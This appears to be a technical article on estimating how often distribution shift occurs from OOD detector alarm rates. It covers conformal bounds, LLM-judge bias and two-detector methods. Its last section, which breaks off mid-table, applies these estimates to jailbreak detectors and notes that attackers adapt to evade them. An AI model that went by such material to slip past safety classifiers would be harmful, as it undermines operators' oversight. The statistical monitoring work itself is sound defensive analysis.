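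Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues prove in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) that, for practically any detector that uses a single score, some kinds of shift leave the alarm rate unchanged. They construct such a shift from familiar inputs that have the same score but differ in other ways, making some more common and others less common without changing how often each score occurs. For example, a detector that responded only to brightness would have the same alarm rate if every street scene were replaced by an equally bright picture of the sea. The proof does not show how often undetectable shifts arise in practice, but it means that TPR cannot be guaranteed to be above FPR for every possible shift.

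One could instead try to infer the weights from the detector's scores, which contain more information than a yes or no. Jaziri and colleagues tested several detectors on a classifier of small colour photographs. The scores separated familiar from shifted images well, but they overlapped heavily between kinds of shift, and identifying the kind was much less accurate. They propose a detector, DISC, that takes several measurements while a generative model gradually removes noise from an image. DISC can classify the kind of shift as well as detect it, and an operator would need that classification to estimate each p_k separately.

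The same unevenness occurs outside image classification. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a program that lands a simulated spacecraft, disturbing its flights in nine ways. Several detectors were good at detecting corrupted observations and abrupt changes of regime, but delayed observations and changes in how the craft responded to its controls remained difficult to detect. A single TPR for "disturbed flights" would therefore depend mostly on the choice of disturbances.

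FPR is also an average over easy and hard familiar inputs. In the benchmark by Krumpl and colleagues, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 90.7% when the familiar images were ones the classifier got right, but 67.7% when they were ones it got wrong. For GRAM, both figures were 89.7%. A confidence-based detector might raise false alarms on 2% of the familiar images that its classifier gets right and 15% of those it gets wrong. If the classifier is wrong on 23% of familiar images, FPR is 0.05. If the images become more cluttered, with the same classes, and the classifier is wrong on 38% of them, FPR rises to 0.07. The same rise more than doubled the estimate in the first table.

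### Mild shifts

So far we have treated each input as either shifted or familiar, but many changes come in degrees. For example, accuracy fell step by step across Guérin and colleagues' brightness settings. Haze in front of a camera also varies in degree, and the next table gives assumed figures for it.

| Conditions | Share of images | Probability of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 0.05 |
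| Light haze | 15% | 0.10 |
| Moderate haze | 4% | 0.30 |
| Dense haze | 1% | 0.90 |

The expected alarm rate is 7.6%. An operator who calibrated only on clear and densely hazy images would use TPR = 0.90 and FPR = 0.05 and estimate a shift frequency of 3.1%. The true frequency is 1% if only dense haze counts as shift, 5% if moderate haze also counts, and 20% if any haze does. In effect, the formula counts each less hazy image as a fraction of a densely hazy one, according to how much it raises the probability of an alarm.

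Any of the three definitions works if the calibration data follow it and contain the right mixture of severities. If only dense haze counts as shift, light and moderate haze are familiar inputs, so FPR becomes 0.068 and the estimate is 1%. If any haze counts, TPR falls to 0.18 and the estimate is 20%. But with any of these definitions, the rates depend on the weather. If light haze becomes twice as common, an operator who counts only dense haze gets an estimate of 1.9%, even though dense haze is no more frequent.

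Developers deliberately make classifiers insensitive to mild changes. Li and colleagues point out that network designs and training methods aim to keep predictions the same when, say, an object moves within the picture. Using those predictions to detect a change in appearance conflicts with that aim. They argue that for mild shifts, such as images from another hospital, it is often better for the model to handle the input than for a detector to flag it. They also found that training a model to be uncertain on unusual images lowered its accuracy on images whose appearance had changed by more than ten percentage points.

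A more robust model may therefore raise fewer alarms in the same haze. If it also makes fewer mistakes there, a lower estimate fairly reflects the risk, but it is not evidence that the weather has improved. Tracking the conditions themselves requires either a detector whose scores don't depend on the model that is being updated, or recalibration after each update.

### Language-model judges with borrowed error rates

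Detector benchmarks rarely go on to calculate a frequency estimate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, did so for language models that grade other models' answers, estimating the share of answers that are correct. Correct answers are the positive class, and the judge's "yes" corresponds to an alarm. TPR is then the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and FPR is the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

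In Fiedler's test, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers to a third of the questions, then used those rates to correct both models' scores on the rest. This imitates a common shortcut, in which a company has labels only for its current model and reuses the judge's error rates from that model on a new one.

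The table gives each judge's J for the two models, and three versions of the difference in accuracy, Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Change in J | True difference | Uncorrected | Corrected with Qwen's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 |
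| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model by almost five percentage points, but it was about 12 points behind in the raw scores and 22 to 33 points behind after correction, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The correction increased the error because it applied the same error rates to both scores. This divides the difference between them by J, which enlarges the difference but never reverses its sign.

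Single estimates also failed. Gemma 3's true accuracy in biology was 76.6%. Mistral Large's raw verdicts gave an estimate of 69.9%, but correcting them with the acceptance rates measured on Qwen's answers lowered it to 24.4%. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, and it accepted 60% of Qwen's wrong answers and 65% of Gemma 3's. Given these differences, the bias formula predicts an error of about −46 points, which is most of the actual error of −52. The rest may come from the small calibration samples.

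Because most answers were correct, the change in TPR caused nearly all of the error in the estimate. If shifts were rare, the five-point change in FPR would cause most of the error instead. For example, if a detector had the same assumed and actual rates as Mistral Large, and 2% of inputs were shifted, the estimate would be about 13%.

The same reversal can occur in monitoring. Suppose an operator assumes TPR = 0.90 and FPR = 0.05 for two cameras, but the second camera's FPR is really 0.07. If 3% of the first camera's inputs and 2% of the second's are shifted, the estimates are 3.0% and 4.3%, so the operator sends a technician to the second camera even though the first has more shift.

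Fiedler also ran simulations to find out when correction stops helping. Two models differed in accuracy by five points, and the judge's J was 0.3 on the first. When J was also 0.3 on the second, the raw comparison was biased and correction helped. As J on the second model rose, the corrected comparison became more biased. At 0.6, it was more biased than the raw comparison, and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

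Measuring the error rates separately for each model removes the bias but may leave the estimate imprecise. For Mistral Large in biology, the interval for the corrected difference then ran from −0.64 to +0.53. An estimator that combined the verdicts with new labels for each model did considerably better, though it overstated Gemma 3's lead in biology.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the change in J between models, with intervals, and treating a clear change as a warning. But error rates can differ even when J shows no clear change. On engineering questions with Mistral Large as the judge, the interval for the change in J included zero, yet the judge accepted 36% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and only 20% of Qwen's. The true difference in accuracy was 1 point, but the raw difference was 9 points and the corrected difference was 21. J can stay nearly the same while TPR and FPR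 rise together, as they do when all scores drift towards the threshold. Comparing FPR directly is therefore safer for a detector.

### When only the frequency changes

The correction can still be valid when deployment differs from calibration. Fiedler reports that Lee and colleagues showed it stays valid under a change in the test data if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. For a detector, the corresponding condition is that the probability of an alarm depends only on whether the input is shifted. When this condition holds, both Δ terms in the bias formula are zero at every value of p, so an operator can calibrate on equal numbers of shifted and familiar inputs and apply the rates to a stream in which 1% of inputs are shifted.

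Few detectors have error rates that hold across every kind of shift, because they respond more strongly to some kinds than to others. It is enough, however, for the average error rates to stay constant. They will if the mixture of kinds and severities among shifted inputs stays the same as the number of those inputs changes, and the mixture of easy and hard inputs among the familiar ones stays the same too. A camera that fails in one characteristic way, and does so more often as it ages, might satisfy this condition. A change of season probably would not, since winter brings more shifted images and also changes the kind of shift, replacing haze with snow.

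FPR is probably easier to keep stable than TPR, since it carried over to new test images more reliably in Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues' experiments. Operators can also recheck FPR during deployment by running the detector on inputs they know to be familiar, such as inspected footage from a clear day. With the detector from the first table, about 5,000 such inputs would usually reveal a rise from 0.05 to 0.07. Checking TPR requires examples of the shifts that have actually occurred, and an opponent can deliberately lower TPR by designing inputs that avoid alarms.

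## Contamination tests and new classes: estimating without examples of the shift

An operator may have no examples of the shifts that occur in deployment, or only examples of the wrong kind. Familiar inputs are usually plentiful, so the operator can still measure FPR, but not TPR. The alarm rate then gives only a minimum for the shift frequency. A more precise estimate requires a further assumption, either about what the shifted inputs look like or about how a second detector errs.

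### A minimum from the false-alarm rate

In the first worked example, 6.7% of inputs raise an alarm and FPR is 0.05. The estimated frequency depends heavily on the TPR that the operator puts into the formula:

| Assumed TPR | Estimated shift frequency |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.8% |
| 0.90 | 2.0% |
| 0.50 | 3.8% |
| 0.30 | 6.8% |
| 0.10 | 34% |
| 0.067 | 100% |

A detector cannot raise alarms on more than all of the shifted inputs, so TPR = 1 gives the lowest possible frequency. Apart from sampling error,

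p ≥ (t − FPR) / (1 − FPR)

This bound holds for any mixture of shifts, including unanticipated ones. It has no matching upper bound, because a shift that raises alarms on only 6.7% of its inputs could make up the whole stream.

On average, the bound equals the true frequency multiplied by (TPR − FPR)/(1 − FPR), so it recovers 89% of the shift if the true TPR is 0.90 and 26% if it is 0.30.

When TPR is unknown, an alarm rate below FPR does not necessarily mean that FPR is wrong. The shifted inputs might raise almost no alarms, as when a camera freezes on one very ordinary frame. If FPR is in fact 5% and the alarm rate is 3%, familiar inputs can make up at most 0.03/0.05 = 60% of the stream, so at least 40% of the inputs must be shifted.

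Rough limits on TPR would also give a maximum, as they do when the possible kinds of shift are known. *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* (Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal, 1995) applied this idea to a survey that tested 162 Cambodian refugees for a parasitic worm. Stool examinations found the worm in 25% of them. Such examinations produce few false positives, but specialists thought they might detect only about 7% to 47% of infections. Setting the detection rate to 1 and the false-positive rate to 0.05 gives a minimum prevalence of 21%. With the specialists' ranges as prior distributions, the estimate was 74%, far above this minimum, with a 95% interval from 41% to 98%.

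### Conformal p-values and Storey's estimator

The bound can use any threshold for which the operator knows FPR. Conformal p-values put every threshold on one scale. The operator sets aside m0 familiar inputs that played no part in training the detector, scores them, and compares each new input with them:

conformal p-value = (1 + number of held-out inputs that score at least as unusual) / (m0 + 1)

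A new input that scores as more unusual than all but 19 of 999 held-out inputs has a p-value of 0.02. (These p-values describe single inputs and are unrelated to the shift frequency p.) If the new input is familiar, its rank among the held-out inputs is random, so its p-value is equally likely to be 0.001, 0.002, or any other multiple of 0.001 up to 1. An alarm that fires at p-values of λ or less therefore has a false-alarm rate of λ, whichever detector produced the scores.

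Statisticians already had an estimator for the share of unusual cases in a large set of p-values. Vejling, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition*, write Storey's estimator as

1 − (number of p-values above λ) / (n(1 − λ))

The p-values above λ belong to inputs that raise no alarm, and their share of the trace is 1 − t. Substituting this share into Storey's estimator gives 1 − (1 − t)/(1 − λ), which simplifies to (t − λ)/(1 − λ). Since FPR = λ, this is the Rogan–Gladen estimator with TPR = 1, and its expected value is the minimum frequency derived above.

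A higher λ makes the detector more sensitive, which brings the expected bound closer to the true frequency but adds noise. The next table compares two streams that both have an alarm rate of 6.7% at λ = 0.05, one with 2% of inputs shifted and a TPR of 0.90, the other with 6.8% shifted and a TPR of 0.30. The other rows assume that familiar and shifted scores follow normal distributions with the same spread.

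| λ (false-alarm rate) | Expected bound, 2% shifted | Expected bound, 6.8% shifted | Standard error with 10,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.3 points |
| 0.20 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 0.5 points |
| 0.50 | 2.0% | 5.0% | 1.0 points |
| 0.80 | 2.0% | 5.9% | 2.0 points |

The two streams can be distinguished from a log of the raw scores, but not from a log of only the verdicts at λ = 0.05. The standard errors assume that FPR is exactly λ, but with 1,000 held-out inputs, calibration error alone would be about 3 points at λ = 0.5.

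*DSDE* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Storey recommended λ = 0.5, but it uses a rule that chooses λ from the data instead. When p-values are sorted from smallest to largest, those of familiar inputs rise in a straight line, while those of shifted inputs cluster at the low end. The rule sets λ where the sorted values begin to rise more steeply. *DSDE* applies the rule to OOD detection, but to estimate a different share, the fraction of seven networks for which a single image is familiar. On small colour photographs, this reduced the miss rate to 3.3%, from 11.1% for the best single-network detector. The same rule could choose λ for a trace of many inputs scored by one detector.

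### A minimum that holds with stated confidence

Storey's estimate is at or below the true frequency on average, but a single estimate can exceed it. With 10,000 verdicts, 1,000 held-out inputs, TPR = 0.90 and a true frequency of 2%, about four estimates in ten would be above 2%. If no inputs were shifted, about half the estimates would be above zero.

The guarantee for conformal p-values is also an average over possible calibration sets, while an operator has only one, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. If that set contains too few unusual inputs, the detector will raise too many false alarms for as long as the operator uses it. The shared calibration set also makes the p-values of different inputs depend on one another. The correlation between any two is only about 1/m0, but its effect accumulates over a long trace, and deployment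 traces are often far longer than calibration sets. Bates and colleagues examined Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values into one test for the presence of any outliers. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the actual rate was 20.5% with three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, and it approaches 50% as that ratio grows.

Their remedy is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate that holds, with a chosen probability, at every threshold at once. Putting such a limit into the bound in place of the measured FPR makes the bound lower but safer. For the 670 alarms in 10,000 verdicts, a normal approximation at the single threshold λ = 0.05 shows the cost:

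| Knowledge of FPR | Minimum shift frequency |
|---|---|
| Expected value, with no allowance for chance | 1.8% |
| 95% confidence, FPR known exactly | 1.4% |
| 95% confidence, 10,000 held-out inputs | 1.2% |
| 95% confidence, 1,000 held-out inputs | 0.5% |

Vejling and colleagues turn Storey's estimator into a test of whether contamination exceeds a tolerated share. Their example is a hospital that wants to buy images from other hospitals but not images taken under very different conditions. The test has four steps:

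1. Assume that the contaminated share is exactly the tolerated one. The number of familiar images in a sample then follows a binomial distribution.
2. For each possible number of familiar images, calculate how many of their p-values should exceed λ. This distribution depends only on the sample sizes and λ.
3. Assume that no contaminated image has a p-value above λ, which is the case TPR = 1.
4. Reject the source if the observed number of p-values above λ is improbably small.

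A contaminated image with a p-value above λ only makes rejection less likely, so the probability of wrongly rejecting an acceptable source stays within the chosen limit, whatever the contamination looks like.

In the main experiment, the buyer had 100 retinal photographs, used 60 to train the score and 40 for calibration, and inspected 40 images from each of ten sources. A random share of each source, between 0 and 1, was contaminated with images from another collection of retinal photographs. With a 10% limit on the expected share of wrong rejections, the Storey-type test rejected 91% of the contaminated sources when the buyer tolerated no contamination, 81% of those above a tolerance of 10%, and 70% of those above 20%. In a harder simulation, half of the sources were exactly at the tolerated share. Wrong rejections then made up 10.6%, 7.1% and 4.9% of all rejections for the three tolerances,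 close to or below the 10% limit even with only 40 calibration images. But the contamination in these experiments was mostly heavy. If only 2% of a source's images were shifted, more than four in ten samples of 40 would contain no shifted image.

The score in this experiment came from a classifier trained to distinguish the buyer's 60 training images from a mix of the 40 calibration images and the images from the sources. Such training keeps the p-values valid because it treats calibration images and new images alike. It also means a detector can adapt to a shift for which nobody has labels, which raises TPR and brings the bound closer to the true frequency. The guarantee requires familiar inputs in deployment to be interchangeable with the calibration inputs. Vejling and colleagues note that this requirement rules out some uses with time series. Consecutive video frames would often violate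 it.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing the data

An ordinary 95% limit is not valid if an operator calculates the bound at many thresholds and reports the highest. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives limits that allow for this choice. Most earlier methods control the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, but the actual share in one dataset can be much higher. The p-values of familiar inputs have the same joint distribution for every detector and dataset, so Song and colleagues simulate them to derive an upper limit on the number of false alarms. This limit holds at all thresholds at once with a chosen probability, for example 90%.

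The method uses this limit to rule out values for the number of familiar inputs. In the worked example, 9,330 inputs raised no alarm. If r inputs were familiar, about 0.95r should have raised no alarm, so r can be at most 9,821, and at least 179 inputs (1.8%) were shifted. This calculation ignores chance. Allowing for the largest plausible number of false alarms raises the maximum r and lowers the minimum number of shifted inputs. The method repeats the comparison at every threshold and keeps the strictest result, and the stated confidence still holds.

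Choosing among detectors causes the same difficulty. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2023) shows that trying several classifiers and tests and keeping the most appealing result leads to too many false positives. Its method, ACODE, uses the data to choose the classifier and the test while preserving the guarantee. ACODE finds a lower limit on the number of outliers by looking for the largest group of inputs that could plausibly all be familiar. If that group contains 9,850 of 10,000 inputs, the lower limit is 150, though the method need not determine which inputs are the outliers.

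Magnani and colleagues tested it on simulated particle collisions, with test sets of 10,000 events in which unusual ones were rare and hard to recognise. Its 90% lower limits on the number of unusual events were much more informative than a count of the events that a standard procedure could identify individually.

Part of the gain comes from using all the scores instead of counting those beyond a threshold. Suppose a shifted input's score is distributed like the higher of two familiar scores, so it looks more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar input two times in three. The expected Storey bound is then λ · p, which recovers a twentieth of the shifted share p at λ = 0.05 and half of it at λ = 0.5. Magnani and colleagues cite a 1953 result that the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of all new inputs with those of the familiar ones, is the most powerful rank-based test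 when the share of such shifted inputs is small.

### When the familiar classes change proportions

These bounds allow for an unknown TPR but still depend on a stable FPR. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that FPR can change with the mix of familiar classes, even if each class looks the same, because a detector raises false alarms more often on some classes than on others. If FPR is 0.02 for cars and 0.12 for bicycles, a fall in the cars' share of familiar images from 70% to 50% raises the overall FPR from 0.05 to 0.07. Using the old FPR would then give a minimum of 2.1% even in a stream with no new class. Setting a separate threshold for each class can reduce this problem, because the mix doesn't affect the overall FPR if all classes have the same FPR.

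*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) also estimates the changing proportions of the known classes. In open-set label shift, the known classes look the same in deployment as in training but may become more or less common, and one new class may appear. The paper's example is a diagnostic system used while the usual diseases change in prevalence and a new one, such as COVID-19, appears. The developers have labelled training data and a large set of unlabelled deployment data, and they want to estimate the new class's share of the deployment data.

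With only one known class, the problem is to separate a familiar population from everything else. That class can be any condition, such as clear weather, and the new class can be a change in appearance. With several known classes, the assumption that each class keeps its appearance rules out the changes in surroundings and camera in Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues' streams.

### Why the share may have no unique value

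A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows with a short argument that the new class's share is not identifiable without a further assumption. Suppose 2% of deployment images show a new class and 98% show known ones. The same collection of images would result if only 49% showed known classes and the new class made up the other 51%, but consisted mostly of images indistinguishable from the known ones. The same construction works for any share between 2% and 100%, so the data can give only a minimum for the new class's share.

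The new class's share of the deployment data becomes identifiable if some region of inputs contains familiar data but never the new class. Suppose there is one known class, and 40% of the training images fall in that region but only 39.2% of the deployment images do. All the deployment images in the region are familiar, so familiar images make up 0.392/0.40, or 98%, of the deployment data, and the new class makes up 2%.

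This is Storey's estimator again. The region contains the inputs that raise no alarm at a threshold with λ = 0.60, and the alarm rate is 0.608, so the estimate is (0.608 − 0.60)/0.40 = 2%. Because no inputs from the new class fall in the region, TPR at that threshold is 1, and the minimum equals the true share.

With several known classes, the region must also contain enough information to determine their proportions. Garg and colleagues prove that such a region is necessary, but they also construct a case where two such regions give different answers. They give two stronger conditions, either of which is sufficient: each known class has part of the region to itself, or the new class does not overlap with the known classes anywhere. An operator can judge whether these conditions are plausible, but cannot confirm them without examples of the new class.

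### Estimating the share from unlabelled data

The method of Garg and colleagues, called PULSE, assumes that each known class has a region of its own. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled data from the known classes.
2. For each known class, find a range of high classifier scores that contains almost only that class. Compare how often training and deployment inputs fall in this range to estimate the class's share of the deployment data.
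3. Use these estimates only to determine the proportions of the known classes relative to one another, and resample the training data to match. The deployment data are now a mixture of the resampled training data and the new class.
4. Train a second classifier to distinguish the resampled training data from the deployment data. In each round, leave out the deployment inputs that look most familiar, because they probably belong to known classes.
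5. Estimate the new class's share from a range of this classifier's scores that contains almost only familiar inputs, and alternate between this step and the previous one.

A simpler method estimates each known class's share separately and subtracts the total from 1, but the errors accumulate over the classes. The table compares the two methods' absolute errors in estimating the new class's share.

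| Data | PULSE | Separate estimates for each known class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.008 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 0.078 | 0.298 |
| Entity30 (photographs) | 0.054 | 0.394 |
| Newsgroups-20 (text) | 0.061 | 0.373 |
| Tabula Muris (biology) | 0.058 | 0.307 |
| BreakHis (tumour images) | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| DermNet (skin diseases) | 0.043 | 0.313 |

PULSE had the smaller error of the two on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, however, a plain classifier that distinguished training from deployment data did better than PULSE, with an error of 0.046. The classifier's error on CIFAR-10 was 0.331.

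In these experiments the new class made up between 22% and 64% of the deployment data, so an error of five percentage points is tolerable, but the same error would be more than twice as large as a share of 2%. The method also depends on score ranges that contain almost only one class, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail without them.

Liu and colleagues replace the empty region with an assumption about the form of the differences between classes. The probability density of each class k, including the new one, must be related to that of a reference class by

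f_k(x) = f_0(x) · exp(α_k + β_k · φ(x))

Here φ(x) is a list of features that the user chooses, such as the measurements themselves or the output of a trained network, and the method estimates α_k and β_k. The density f_0 can have any shape. Normal distributions with different means and the same spread have this relationship. They overlap everywhere, which violates PULSE's assumption, but the share is still identifiable in Liu and colleagues' model. The method finds the share that makes the data most probable and, unlike PULSE, provides confidence intervals.

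They tested both methods on simulated normal data with three known classes, a new class with a true share of 40%, and 1,200 inputs each for training and deployment. The typical error in estimating the new class's share was 4 percentage points for their method and 10 for PULSE. Their 95% intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time. The simulated data fitted their model exactly, which gave their method an advantage.

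On real mobile phone data, with the most expensive price range as the new class, the two methods estimated the new class's share about equally well. The true share was again 40%. The semiparametric estimate was 41.4%, with an interval from 38.7% to 44.2%, and the PULSE estimate was 38.8%. PULSE did much worse on the known classes, estimating a share of 37% for one that made up 20%.

The semiparametric method's theory requires the new class to have a non-negligible share, so its intervals have no guarantee when the monitored stream has no shift. One of the conformal bounds is a better choice for an operator who first needs to know whether any shift occurred.

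### Two detectors over two periods

A second detector can take the place of assumptions about the shifted inputs. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two imperfect medical tests, used together on two populations with different disease rates, can be used to estimate both disease rates and all four error rates. In monitoring, the two populations are two periods with different shift frequencies.

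Each of the two detectors either flags an input or doesn't, so every input falls into one of four groups. The four shares add up to 1, which leaves three independent proportions per period, or six over the two periods. This equals the number of unknowns, which are the TPR and FPR of each detector and the shift frequency in each period. One detector in one period gives one proportion for three unknowns, and two detectors in one period give three proportions for five unknowns.

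Suppose detector A has TPR = 0.90 and FPR = 0.05, detector B has TPR = 0.70 and FPR = 0.10, and the operator knows none of these rates. Each period has 10,000 inputs, with 2% shifted in the first and 20% in the second. If the detectors err independently, the expected counts are:

| Alarms | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 175 | 1,300 |
| A only | 495 | 900 |
| B only | 945 | 900 |
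| Neither | 8,385 | 6,900 |

The shift frequencies follow in four steps:

1. In each period, multiply the two alarm rates and subtract the product from the share of inputs that set off both detectors. If errors are independent, the result is p(1 − p) · J_A · J_B, because only shift makes the alarms coincide more often than chance. The values are 0.0100 and 0.0816.
2. Multiply the rise in A's alarm rate between the periods (0.220 − 0.067) by the rise in B's (0.220 − 0.112). The product, 0.0165, equals δ² · J_A · J_B, where δ is the rise in shift frequency.
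3. Divide each result from step 1 by this product. The error rates cancel, leaving a₁ = 0.605 and a₂ = 4.938, which are the values of p(1 − p)/δ² in the two periods.
4. Calculate δ = 1/√[(a₂ − a₁ + 1)² + 4a₁] = 0.18. The first frequency is [1 − (a₂ − a₁ + 1) · δ]/2 = 2%, and the second is 20%.

The error rates can be calculated from the alarm rates. For example, A's J is 0.153/0.18 = 0.85, and its FPR is 0.067 − 0.02 × 0.85 = 0.05.

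There is also a mirror solution with a negative δ, in which 98% and 80% of inputs are shifted and each detector's TPR and FPR swap. The operator can reject it by assuming that both detectors do better than chance. If the shift frequency is the same in both periods, the product in step 2 is zero and the method fails. The method also requires the error rates to be the same in both periods, so a different kind of shift in the second period could make the estimates wrong.

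Hui and Walter applied their method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease. They also estimated that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% that another study had found among patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis.

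### Detectors that fail together

Hui and Walter thought it was reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is less reasonable for two skin tests on the arm, and for many pairs of OOD detectors. The maximum softmax probability, the energy score and the distance to the nearest training example can all be computed from the same network. If the network gives a picture of a dog the same features as a picture of a cat, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, every score based on those features will tend to miss the dog. A cluttered but familiar photograph can also set off several detectors at once.

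Even moderate dependence distorts the estimates. Suppose the false alarms of A and B have a correlation of 0.3, while each detector's error rates stay the same. In the first period, 367 inputs set off both detectors instead of 175. The method counts the extra joint alarms as shift and estimates frequencies of 5.6% and 23%, when the true values are 2% and 20%. It also overstates the detectors' accuracy, estimating A's FPR at 0.017 instead of 0.05.

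More periods would not solve this. As the shift frequency changes, the shares of the four groups move along a straight line from their values in a stream with no shift to their values in a wholly shifted one. Extra periods locate the line more precisely but don't show where it ends, and the method finds the ends only by assuming independence. However, a period that falls clearly off the line is evidence that the error rates have changed.

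Three detectors give seven proportions in a single period, enough to estimate their six error rates and the frequency of shift, but only if their errors are independent. Standard methods need at least four tests to estimate the dependence as well, as Dendukuri and Joseph (2001) note in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*. With fewer tests, Dendukuri and Joseph use prior distributions for the error rates and the dependence, and the estimates depend strongly on those priors even with unlimited data.

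They also describe how tests that work in different ways can still be dependent. A more severe infection involves more parasites, which makes it easier to find under a microscope and may also strengthen the result of another test. Similarly, a detector that reads the camera's exposure settings and one that reads the network's features have less in common than two scores from the same network, but dense haze may set off both, and light haze may set off neither.

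## A detector of adversarial prompts

Some unusual inputs are deliberate. The best-known kind for a language model is a jailbreak, a request worded to obtain harmful content that the model would otherwise refuse to produce. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest applying their method to any event that a detector can recognise, such as adversarial attacks and prompt violations. In this use, attacks replace shifted inputs and harmless requests replace familiar ones.

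### One attack in a thousand requests

*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) presents a small language model for cybersecurity work. Its fast mode scores a request in about 8 milliseconds without generating text, so an operator could screen all traffic with it. Mayoral-Vilches tested it on WildJailbreak, which has 2,000 harmful requests written as jailbreaks and 210 harmless ones. The detector had no training on this dataset.

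| Alarm threshold | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.889 | 0.067 | 0.822 |
| 0.2 | 0.955 | 0.162 | 0.793 |

Suppose a company uses the threshold of 0.3 on 100,000 requests, of which 100 (0.1%) are attacks. The detector raises about 89 correct alarms and 6,693 false ones. The alarm rate is 6.8%, and only 1.3% of the alarms are correct. On the test set, where nine requests in ten are attacks, more than 99% of the alarms were correct.

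With exact error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula would recover the attack frequency of 0.1%. But the FPR was estimated from about 14 false alarms in 210 requests, so its 95% interval is roughly 0.04 to 0.11. The formula gives an attack frequency of 3.3% at an FPR of 0.04 and a negative frequency at 0.11, so the corrected frequency could be anything from 0 to about 3%. The Lang–Reiczigel interval, which also accounts for the other sampling errors, is 0% to 3.6%.

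The WildJailbreak test set has too many attacks and too few harmless requests for this purpose. It has nearly ten attacks for each harmless request, but at p = 0.1%, calibration data of a given size would give the most precise estimate with about 800 harmless requests for each attack. Even with a very long trace, the company would need about 725,000 harmless requests in the calibration data to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a frequency of 0.1% from zero. A stricter detector, with an FPR of 0.05% and a TPR of only 0.50, would need about 16,000.

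### Harmless prompts in tests and in traffic

WildJailbreak's harmless prompts are "adversarial-benign", meaning they resemble jailbreaks but contain no harmful request. Most ordinary requests don't resemble jailbreaks, so the FPR in deployment is probably lower than 0.067. If it were 0.01, the alarm rate in the example would be 1.1%, and the formula with an FPR of 0.067 would give an estimated prevalence of −6.8%.

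Other test sets understate the false positive rate (FPR). In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set detector thresholds to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless requests that real people had sent to chatbots. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's representation inside a language model with those of reference prompts. Its FPR on the real requests ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across the four language models it monitored. If we assumed an FPR of 5% and used MTK's average detection rate, the formula would give an estimated attack rate of 7.5% for Llama-3 and 20% for Llama-2, even if every prompt were harmless.

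Thresholds set on real requests did better, but a threshold set on one service's requests can produce a very different alarm rate on another's. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes safety classifiers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. One classifier was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, but it flagged 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic. Using 0.1% as the FPR would make the estimated frequency of attacks negative.

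An operator could instead measure FPR on its own traffic, but someone would first have to remove the attacks. If the operator treats all of a week's requests as harmless, the FPR it measures is that week's alarm rate, and the formula gives zero attacks for that week, however many there were.

### Senders who adapt

Unlike fog, attackers respond to a detector. Cunningham and colleagues note that adversaries typically develop new attacks to get around defences that used to work. A benchmark's TPR is measured on the attacks in that benchmark, so it may not hold for current attackers and may fall as they learn.

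A fall in alarms can therefore mean that there are fewer attacks or that attacks evade the detector more often. The next table compares a starting point with three possible changes, all with FPR = 0.067. The operator uses TPR = 0.889 throughout.

| Situation | True attack frequency | True TPR | Alarm rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 0.889 | 7.5% | 1.0% |
| Fewer attacks | 0.47% | 0.889 | 7.1% | 0.5% |
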